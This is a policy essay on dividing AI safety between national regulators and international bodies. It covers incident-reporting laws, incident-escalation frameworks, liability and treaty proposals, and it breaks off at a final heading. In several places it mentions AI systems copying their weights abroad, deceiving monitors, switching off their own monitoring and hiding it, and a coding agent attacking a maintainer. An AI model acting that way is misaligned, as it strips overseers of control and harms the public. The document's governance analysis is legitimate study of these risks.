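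Most AI failures are local. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who want a global treaty, accept that local or national authorities can handle many AI issues. Their chart of risks puts algorithmic bias, failed medical diagnoses and deaths from self-driving cars well below the global level. People harmed in these ways need a regulator who speaks their language, knows the local hospital or road system and answers to a parliament they can vote for.

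Such regulators already exist. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, according to Rost. It can recall a device, and it has a sensible way to handle software that changes. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make, and needs a new review only for changes beyond those. The administration did not need a treaty for any of this. After Chernobyl, states took eight years to agree on a convention about reactor safety, and it left the decisions with national regulators. AI developers will probably replace their models many times in eight years.

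AI may also be too varied for one regulator. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) notes the debate over whether AI is one policy area or many, but adds that a central body could deal with a limited set of connected issues. A body that covered only frontier models would avoid most of the problem, but it would not address most of the harm that AI does today.

The best argument for national control is that a single global regulator can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous product. If one regulator decides for five countries, there is a 10 per cent chance that the product is approved in all five. If each country has its own regulator and their mistakes are independent, that chance falls to one in 100,000. When one country makes a mistake, the others can also see the damage and avoid repeating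 it. A global regulator that is too strict does harm too, because it keeps a useful medicine or teaching tool from everyone and leaves no country free to show that the product is safe.

That is a strong argument as long as each country's mistake hurts only that country. But if a model could cause a global accident, one approval is enough to endanger everybody. If five independent regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of approving such a model, the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent, roughly four times the risk with a single regulator.

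An international check could add to the national ones instead of replacing them. If a dangerous model needed approval from both its own country's regulator and an international body that also made independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the chance of the model getting through would fall from 41 per cent to about 4 per cent. But the international body could wrongly block a model everywhere, which is a good reason to limit its veto to the few models that could do global harm.

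## Would the post-Chernobyl agreements work for AI failures?

After Chernobyl, governments promised to warn one another of reactor accidents, made it easier to send help, opened their safety work to peer review and improved compensation for foreign victims. They could make similar agreements about AI without first deciding whether an international body should be able to block a model. But each kind of agreement depends on conditions that nuclear power at least partly met and that AI may not.

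### Who would notice an AI failure?

A government has more reason to warn its neighbours if they would find out anyway. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout by itself, and the Soviet Union admitted to an accident within hours of Sweden's first questions.

Outsiders can detect some AI failures too, especially when the harm is public. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give several examples. The monitoring group AI Forensics found that users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Intelligence services and journalists uncovered influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems, according to Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger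 an international response?*

But people who notice harm from an AI may not be able to trace it, whereas Sweden could use the wind direction to help trace the fallout from Chernobyl. In one case, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer knew about the attack at once, but nobody has identified the model or the person running it.

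Outsiders may at first see no sign of the most dangerous AI failures. If a model copies its weights to a foreign server or deceives the people monitoring it, the early evidence is in the developer's records. A cloud company might see a large transfer of data, but it would look much like an ordinary customer's. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of AI incident, the developer holds almost all the early evidence and has the least reason to report it. The people who could judge the harm cannot see what caused it. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents, because other countries cannot count on detecting them independently.

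### Whom AI companies have to tell

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, and those authorities must tell the Commission. The deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or two days in the most urgent cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later.

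For frontier models, companies can meet their reporting duty by following the EU's Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's timetable. A company reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the Commission and national authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

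California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the copy of the law at CounselStack, officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and national security.

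New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls this a marked departure from California's law. Under the act's text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a company can't delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share them with "other governmental entities". A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

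None of these laws requires a government to warn a country outside its own union or federation. The EU's rules do require an American company to tell European authorities about an incident in Europe. But if a model escaped from a laboratory in California and began damaging computers in Brazil, neither California nor New York would have to tell Brazil. The wording of New York's law might permit a warning, but California's list of recipients includes no foreign government.

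Shorter reporting deadlines also help less than they seem to, because they start only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. If a reportable incident stayed hidden that long, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would reduce the total delay only from about 225 days to about 213.

### What counts as an incident

New York's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and actual harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

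If a model copied itself to a rented server abroad and did nothing further for a month, its developer would probably have nothing to report under this law until somebody got hurt, unless the model had deceived the developer while copying itself. The attacks on outsiders during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 would probably not have to be reported either, because the agents deceived strangers and injured nobody. The law also applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so it would not cover a developer that built a frontier model with less computing power.

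*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader definition of an incident for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. For example, a company might have claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. If it then found that the model had helped an amateur try to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

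The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model to find the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega borrowed these rules from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report events, including near-misses, within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024 one plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although no accident was under way.

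A company could avoid having to file reports under this plan by claiming very little in its national security case. Ortega suggests that the agency check each case before the model's release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That should work for known dangers. But the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not apply to a model that escaped during training or internal testing. It also does not require the agency to tell other countries.

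| Rule | Deadline | Who must hear | Must a government warn other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 2 in the most urgent cases | Authorities where the incident occurred, then the Commission | Not outside the EU |
| EU Code of Practice, frontier models | 2 to 15 days | The Commission and national authorities | Not outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |
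| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | A US government agency | No |
| Nuclear notification convention | "Forthwith" | The IAEA and countries at risk | Yes |

### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez and colleagues tried to work out which AI incidents other countries need to hear about. Their framework asks eight questions in order:

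1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control? If so, the incident goes straight to an international response, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
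5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does this reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries have to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near-miss, did it reveal a weakness that other companies or countries share?

The researchers assessed ten incidents and assigned each one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international action is necessary. For each incident, the researchers asked what officials could have known at each point, then changed details to see when the outcome would change. They classed five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

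| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met a condition for an immediate response |
| Grok users made sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert | A near-miss that revealed a wider weakness |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
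| A coding agent attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold for severe harm, but relevant elsewhere |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmation that AI played a part |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
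| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| The Pravda network put propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part. Gomez and colleagues compare it with existing laws and conclude that rules applying only after harm is confirmed take effect too late. A developer may see its model's weights leave its servers, or see a model help with a weapon, but it cannot see what happens next, and by the time somebody confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this delay by requiring governments to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

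Gomez and colleagues make this criticism of both the EU's AI Act and SB 53. In SB 53, they find that only the clause on deceiving the developer applies without confirmed harm. The EU's Code of Practice seems to go further, since it counts major security breaches, including the removal of model weights, as serious incidents, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

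The laws also treat each incident separately, so they can miss harm that builds up from thousands of small events. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to add up computer failures that share a cause. Some legal tests, such as whether a company has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights, are too vague to apply quickly. Others set precise but very high thresholds. California's requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which would exclude a breach that seriously distressed 10,000 people.

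Steady harms are harder still, because they have no beginning to trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring them the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise well above normal. An AI company could do the same with the share of its users who show signs of a mental health crisis, once companies agree on how to measure that share.

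The ten incidents are less useful as evidence about a global AI accident. Most involved deliberate misuse, weak security or slow psychological harm, and only the coding agent resembled a misaligned system acting by itself. Somebody had noticed all ten, so they can't show how many incidents go undetected. Two of the five escalations, Grok and ChatGPT, depended heavily on judgement. Both cases reached only level 3 in each category of harm, and the framework has no rule for combining categories, so other assessors might have stopped at an alert. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors could disagree.

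Still, the conclusion about waiting for harm follows from what a developer can and cannot see, and does not depend on these cases. A warning agreement for AI would therefore need an earlier trigger than the nuclear convention's, which is an actual or likely release of radioactive material. Under Europe's nuclear alert system, a government must warn others once it takes measures to protect its own people. An AI agreement could similarly require a company to report whenever it withdraws a model or cuts its agents off from the internet for safety reasons. Customers would notice many of these actions, so outsiders could check whether the company had reported them. But a company that feared publicity might wait longer before acting.

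### Help from abroad

The nuclear assistance convention was written for an emergency in a known place, whose government could ask for doctors, engineers and equipment. Help with an AI failure could arrive much faster. If a faulty model ran on its developer's computers in the United States, the developer could switch it off for hospitals in Kenya within minutes, without sending anybody there.

The convention fits an escaped model less well. It leaves each government in charge on its own territory, but copies of a model might be running in many territories, and one surviving copy could make more. A country that responded badly to fallout mostly harmed its own people, whereas a country that failed to stop a spreading model could undo everyone else's work. If 20 countries each had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping their copies in time, all 20 would succeed only about 36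 per cent of the time.

Countries would also have to know when to ask for help. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers set and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. But they warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that better containment depends on advances in technical AI safety. A treaty can speed up requests for help, but until those advances are made, the countries that respond may still lack a way to contain the AI.

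The legal protection that the 1986 assistance convention gives helpers would also work well for AI failures. An engineer who enters a company's network in another country to delete a dangerous model may break that country's computer-crime laws or shut down something important by mistake. Governments could agree in advance who may do this, who can request it, and who pays for mistakes.

Expert help would be harder to find after an AI accident than after a nuclear one. Dozens of countries had reactor engineers in 1986, but the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it, which might also have caused the accident. If an AI agreement were as voluntary as the nuclear one, most countries would depend on the goodwill of a few American and Chinese firms.

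### Reviewers inside AI companies

Peer review needs reviewers who understand the technology, enough access to find faults, and someone to act on the criticism. National AI institutes have some of these experts. Several institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could help them compare methods and results. The network resembles the meetings of nuclear regulators, but many of those regulators can order a reactor to close, while Britain's AI institute could not block a model's release as of early 2026.

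Outside evaluators have recently gained more access, at least at two companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups, including Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The groups may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

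This is better access than a nuclear review team gets in a three-week visit, and the findings may reach the public, unlike those of the nuclear operators' association. But the companies invited the evaluators, just as governments must invite the IAEA's safety teams. And when one company invites evaluators, other governments learn nothing about its competitors.

Cooperation was also easier for nuclear operators because plants in different countries rarely competed for the same customers. AI companies sell similar products worldwide, so engineers at one company would be reluctant to show their methods to engineers at another. Independent evaluators partly solve this problem. AI companies may also share the main motive that brought nuclear operators together, since a disaster at one company could bring strict laws or a public backlash against all of them.

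The timing of reviews would have to change. Nuclear reviews can be three or four years apart, and an AI company may release several models in that time. Reviewers would have to stay at the company or concentrate on practices that outlast a single model, such as how the company investigates warnings and who can stop a release.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration covering parts of all four kinds of agreement. The full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, and notes that the United States,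 China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Its language on testing is fairly strong. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Limiting shutdown to models within their control is realistic, but it excludes stolen copies and published weights.

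The declaration is weaker on warning. It calls rapid alert systems essential and commits the signatories to sharing information, but they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. It sets no deadline, lists no reportable incidents and names no office to call. It does include "precursor signals of serious harm", so the signatories at least had early warnings in mind. They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which matter more for AI than they did for fallout, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a failure.

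The Paris Call contains no duty to help another country after an accident. Governments recognise that their laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they set no rule on compensation. Developers are to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The Paris Call therefore leaves safety to each state, as the nuclear convention did.

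CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call is weak. I think that is fair, since nobody can enforce it and it sets no common limits on risk. The first statements after Chernobyl were not binding either, and a treaty on warning followed within five months. But the Soviet Union, which had caused the accident, signed that treaty, whereas the two countries with the leading AI developers have not joined the Paris Call.

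### Who could pay for a global accident?

Victims of an AI failure would find it harder to prove their case than victims of fallout. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company may be responsible, but the law is unsettled on what the American developer owes. The patient would have to show what went wrong inside a system that even its makers do not fully understand, possibly in a foreign court.

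Strict liability removes part of this problem, because a victim has to prove that the system caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Nuclear law also makes the reactor's operator the only party liable, but it is less clear who should have this role in AI. A start-up that adapts someone else's model may be too small to pay, while the original developer may not know how the start-up used it. Tran considers it nearly impossible in practice to choose one responsible company.

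A pooled fund collects money from many companies or countries before anyone knows who will need it. It can pay even when the responsible company is bankrupt or can't be identified. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. Nuclear law combines a fund with insurance. Under the Paris convention, as Tran describes it, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country of the accident at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million.

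A similar scheme could work well for a moderate AI failure. Its €1.5 billion would cover most of the $1.9 billion that 2,000 companies lost in the earlier example. But Tran warns that public money would let AI companies keep their profits while taxpayers bore the losses, and that countries without an AI industry might object to paying for other countries' mistakes. Charging developers according to the risk they create would answer part of this objection.

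If a global accident caused $100 trillion of harm, as in the earlier illustration, €1.5 billion would cover only about 0.002 per cent of it. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1 per cent, so strict liability would give it no added incentive to prevent the other $99 trillion of harm.

The company's government could promise to pay instead. But in the same illustration, it would accept the $100 billion delay only if it had to bear 20 per cent of the harm rather than 5. It would then owe foreigners about $15 trillion, roughly half of what the United States produces in a year. No country is likely to make such a promise, and no court could force a powerful country to keep it.

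Compensation fails if an accident kills everyone or leaves no working courts. The company or government responsible would then pay nothing, so the risk of such an accident would not add to the compensation it expects to pay. Insurance can influence behaviour before an accident, because careless companies pay higher premiums. But Tran notes that insurers do best with risks that are foreseeable and limited in size, and the chance of losing control of a future AI system is neither.

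### Would a smaller accident lead to treaties?

Many people expect a serious but survivable AI accident, often called a warning shot, to persuade governments to cooperate, as Chernobyl did. But not all disasters have led to treaties, and some have produced little more than speeches. Five conditions seem to have determined whether a treaty followed: an international body that can organise the talks, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use.

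If a misaligned AI agent shut down payment systems in a dozen countries for a week, the accident would easily meet the condition of harm in several countries, which Three Mile Island did not. But its cause would be harder to establish than Chernobyl's. Radioactive material led investigators to one reactor, whereas the agent's developer might blame a hacker or the customer who gave the agent too much access. Governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the dispute made cooperation harder. The developer would also hold most of the evidence and have a reason to keep it private.

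AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA of 1986. National institutes have formed a network, but there is no body that both the United States and China trust to draft a treaty. Governments could use the United Nations, though they would have to assemble the technical staff during the crisis.

Governments' interests might not align either. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because the American manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to support the treaty. An AI company has no equally profitable substitute for its best model. A frightened government might slow its own developers down, or it might decide it had to reach the next model before its rival. After Fukushima, the United States, China and India refused compulsory reviews even though the IAEA was ready and the cause was clear, which shows how much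 aligned interests matter.

Governments could fairly quickly write a treaty that creates a duty to warn, using New York's 72-hour deadline and the conditions for immediate escalation that Gomez and colleagues propose. A treaty that required developers to keep powerful models under control would be much harder to write, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

A smaller AI accident might well lead to a treaty on warning, and perhaps one on assistance, if the United States and China wanted them. It would be less likely to lead to binding safety rules, which Chernobyl did not produce either. The 1986 treaties came quickly partly because the IAEA already had guidelines to build on, so governments that hope to agree on treaties as quickly after an AI accident would need to have drafts ready beforehand.

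## Proposals for dividing AI safety between states and an international body

Researchers have already drafted several ways of dividing AI safety between states and an international body. They differ mainly over who decides whether a company may build or run a dangerous system. The proposals fall into five groups:

- **Checks for hidden use:** safety stays national, and an international body looks only for secret or forbidden projects.
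- **Certified regulators:** states regulate developers, and an international body judges whether the regulators are good enough.
- **Inspected developers:** an international agency sets safety standards and inspects the companies.
- **International consent:** states keep ordinary safety, but the most dangerous systems need foreign approval or are illegal everywhere.
- **Coordination only:** national regulators work together without a new body.

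To compare these proposals, suppose a company has a national licence to train a frontier model in a data centre that it has declared to everyone. Partway through training, its engineers discover that the model has been switching off some of its own monitoring and concealing this. They see it as an early sign of loss of control, and the company tells its regulator. The regulator wants to stop the training, but the government lets it continue because it believes a foreign rival is six months behind. The company has obeyed the law, and nobody has hidden any chips.

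### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four problems: how societies first try to control a new technology, how rival states compete, which international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home. Works that compare AI with reactor safety mostly belong to the domestic group and use national regulators as their model. But many works on international institutions also propose a new body to set safety standards and check compliance, so the literature does not consistently follow the nuclear practice of leaving safety to national regulators.

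Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even when a policy would not transfer, in reply to critics who often object that the two are too different to compare. For example, according to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same resistance from that country's rivals.

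### Checks for hidden use

The simplest proposal divides responsibility the way nuclear oversight does. Governments would license developers and deal with accidents, while international inspectors would keep track of chips. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for an agency that would verify how people use advanced chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

Two plans in Hatz's review come close to dividing AI safety between states and an international body. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict chip sales to countries that did not join. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would allow a limited spread of advanced AI under agreed norms of use, and might need less intrusive inspection.

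Tracking chips is promising. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that their supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

In the test case, however, the inspectors would count the chips and find them all in place. The government could even use their report to reassure its neighbours. The inspectors would have grounds to object only if the training exceeded a limit that the country had promised to respect.

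Defenders could reply that this kind of inspection would still reduce the pressure to continue. The government ignored the warning because it feared a rival, and inspectors might be able to show that the rival was not training anything comparable. That would help only if the rival was holding back. If the rival was six months behind and working openly, accurate inspections would confirm the government's fear.

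### Certified regulators

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and assess whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

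The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and another to operate as a large AI company. The owner of a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works partly this way. The United States can ban airlines from countries that do not meet international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest making such trade rules a condition of certification. Countries would then have to punish a violator by default, and would need a collective decision to waive the punishment. Most treaties instead require a decision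 to punish, and each country hopes that another will bear the cost.

National regulators would still inspect the leading companies, mainly to protect the companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues think international inspectors with enough access to judge safety would probably learn the techniques behind the best models and might spread them. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so that each wouldn't have to build an expensive regulator.

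In the test case, the organisation could not stop the training, but it could find that the country no longer enforced the standards and withdraw its certificate. The threat might be enough to stop the training. In the earlier illustration, a government refused a delay that would cost $100 billion because the delay would save its own country only $25 billion. It would accept the delay if continuing also put more than $75 billion of trade at risk. If it thought there was only an even chance that other countries would carry out the threat, more than $150 billion of trade would have to be at risk.

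Other countries may not dare to shut out the United States or China. Trager and colleagues argue that automatic trade rules make punishment more likely, but they admit that the agreement could collapse if a few large markets left. Timing is also a problem, because a training run takes months and investigating a national regulator might take longer.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it also has a large exemption for systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A government could keep a civilian project going outside the rules by taking it over. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to come more slowly and hope that civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for them. That order is sensible for negotiations, but it leaves out the government projects whose safety inspectors other countries have most reason to distrust.

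### Inspected developers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as countries. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

Belfield expects the agency to develop in stages. National AI institutes would first test models and compare results, then agree on common standards at international summits. The agency would begin by checking that companies had published what they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors to data centres. National regulators would require a safety case before each large training run, and might later have to approve both the run and the model's release. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries from buying large quantities of the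 newest chips if the agency found they were not complying.

Belfield calls this an IAEA for AI, and writes that the IAEA "monitors the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants" to make sure companies and states comply with safeguards. This description confuses safeguards with the IAEA's safety reviews, which are voluntary. An AI agency that checked developers against compulsory safety standards would have a power that governments have repeatedly refused to give the IAEA.

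Plans for an "IAEA for AI" generally include setting and monitoring safety standards, according to Wasil. Brundage wants the agency to audit AI systems at the largest data centres for safety, and credits the IAEA with helping to prevent another accident on Chernobyl's scale. But three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, and the plants that have run safely did so under national regulators. Confusing the IAEA's role with that of national regulators could matter in negotiations, because a government might agree to an "IAEA for AI" believing it would keep the same control over AI that it has over its reactors.

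In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues more cautiously propose an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Like Cass-Beggs and colleagues, they doubt that national regulation can protect a country from accidents that start abroad.

Belfield's inspectors might find the warning signs in the test case if they could examine the model. The agency could then declare that the country was not complying, and other countries could stop selling it chips. Belfield points out that advanced chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them. But the company already has the chips it needs to finish this run.

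The threat would also be weakest against the United States and China, where it matters most. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, without China, so a Chinese company might never come under its rules. If the company were American, allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that leads the arrangement.

Companies will object that foreign inspectors could steal their methods. Belfield suggests monitoring chips remotely, without revealing what they are computing, and inspecting only a few at random to check whether anybody has tampered with the monitoring. That would protect secrets, but it would miss the problem in the test case, because an inspector cannot tell from a chip that a model is deceiving its developers. The agency will have to choose between protecting secrets and checking safety until somebody finds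 a way to test a model's behaviour without learning how it works.

### International consent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can be confident of controlling it. Its researchers have drafted a treaty for this purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to all countries. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

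MIRI's draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | International approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would cover models well below today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. A separate limit of 10²³ calculations would apply to further training of existing models.

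For a training run in the middle range, the developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The technical body could then watch the training and order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

To prevent secret runs, the draft bans anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Chips rarely run at full speed, so in practice it would take longer.

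This works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier models more capable or more efficient, and limits approved training runs to listed techniques.

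A frontier model like the one in the test case would be illegal from the start. Inspectors would only have to find the chips and estimate the number of calculations, so nobody would have to prove that a model is safe. Of all the proposals, this one offers the most protection against a global accident.

A smaller, approved run would be a harder test of the draft. The technical body would see the warning signs and could order a pause, but each member of the Executive Council could veto the body's decisions, and the first two members would be the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would let the American government veto a pause at an American company. China could respond with diplomacy, sanctions or attempts to disrupt the project, but it could not lawfully order the company to stop. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring both countries to approve continuing a run after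 a warning, as they must before a run starts.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, restricting research and creating surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a ban that might last for decades as sacrificing a lot for very little.

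Other proposals, described by Wasil, would confine work on the most advanced AI to a joint international laboratory. Countries would have to look for unauthorised projects elsewhere, but would decide together whether to continue a worrying experiment. Wasil thinks the aim should be to gain time for safety research rather than to delay advanced AI permanently, since political support for any treaty may fade.

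### Coordination only

Some people would rather use existing institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that national and international bodies already cover almost every area where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Governments could update these bodies and agree on common technical standards. Hatz notes that AI governance may develop into a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge.

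Regulators do not need a treaty to work together. In 2024 the British and American AI institutes signed a memorandum on joint testing and staff exchanges. National regulators can also follow one another's decisions or act on their own. In 2015 a Russian airliner crashed soon after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped flights to and from the airport without waiting for an international ruling.

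In the test case, foreign regulators could ask questions, offer to help with tests and bar the finished model from their own markets. A company that sold worldwide would take the threat of a ban seriously. But a model can escape while its developer is still training it, before there is a product to ban.

Supporters can fairly say that voluntary coordination could begin at once, while the other proposals might take years to negotiate. Belfield's proposed agency and MIRI's proposed treaty both start with it. But a country can leave whenever cooperation becomes inconvenient, as the United States did when it withdrew from joint testing with other countries' institutes.

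### If the government keeps the warning secret

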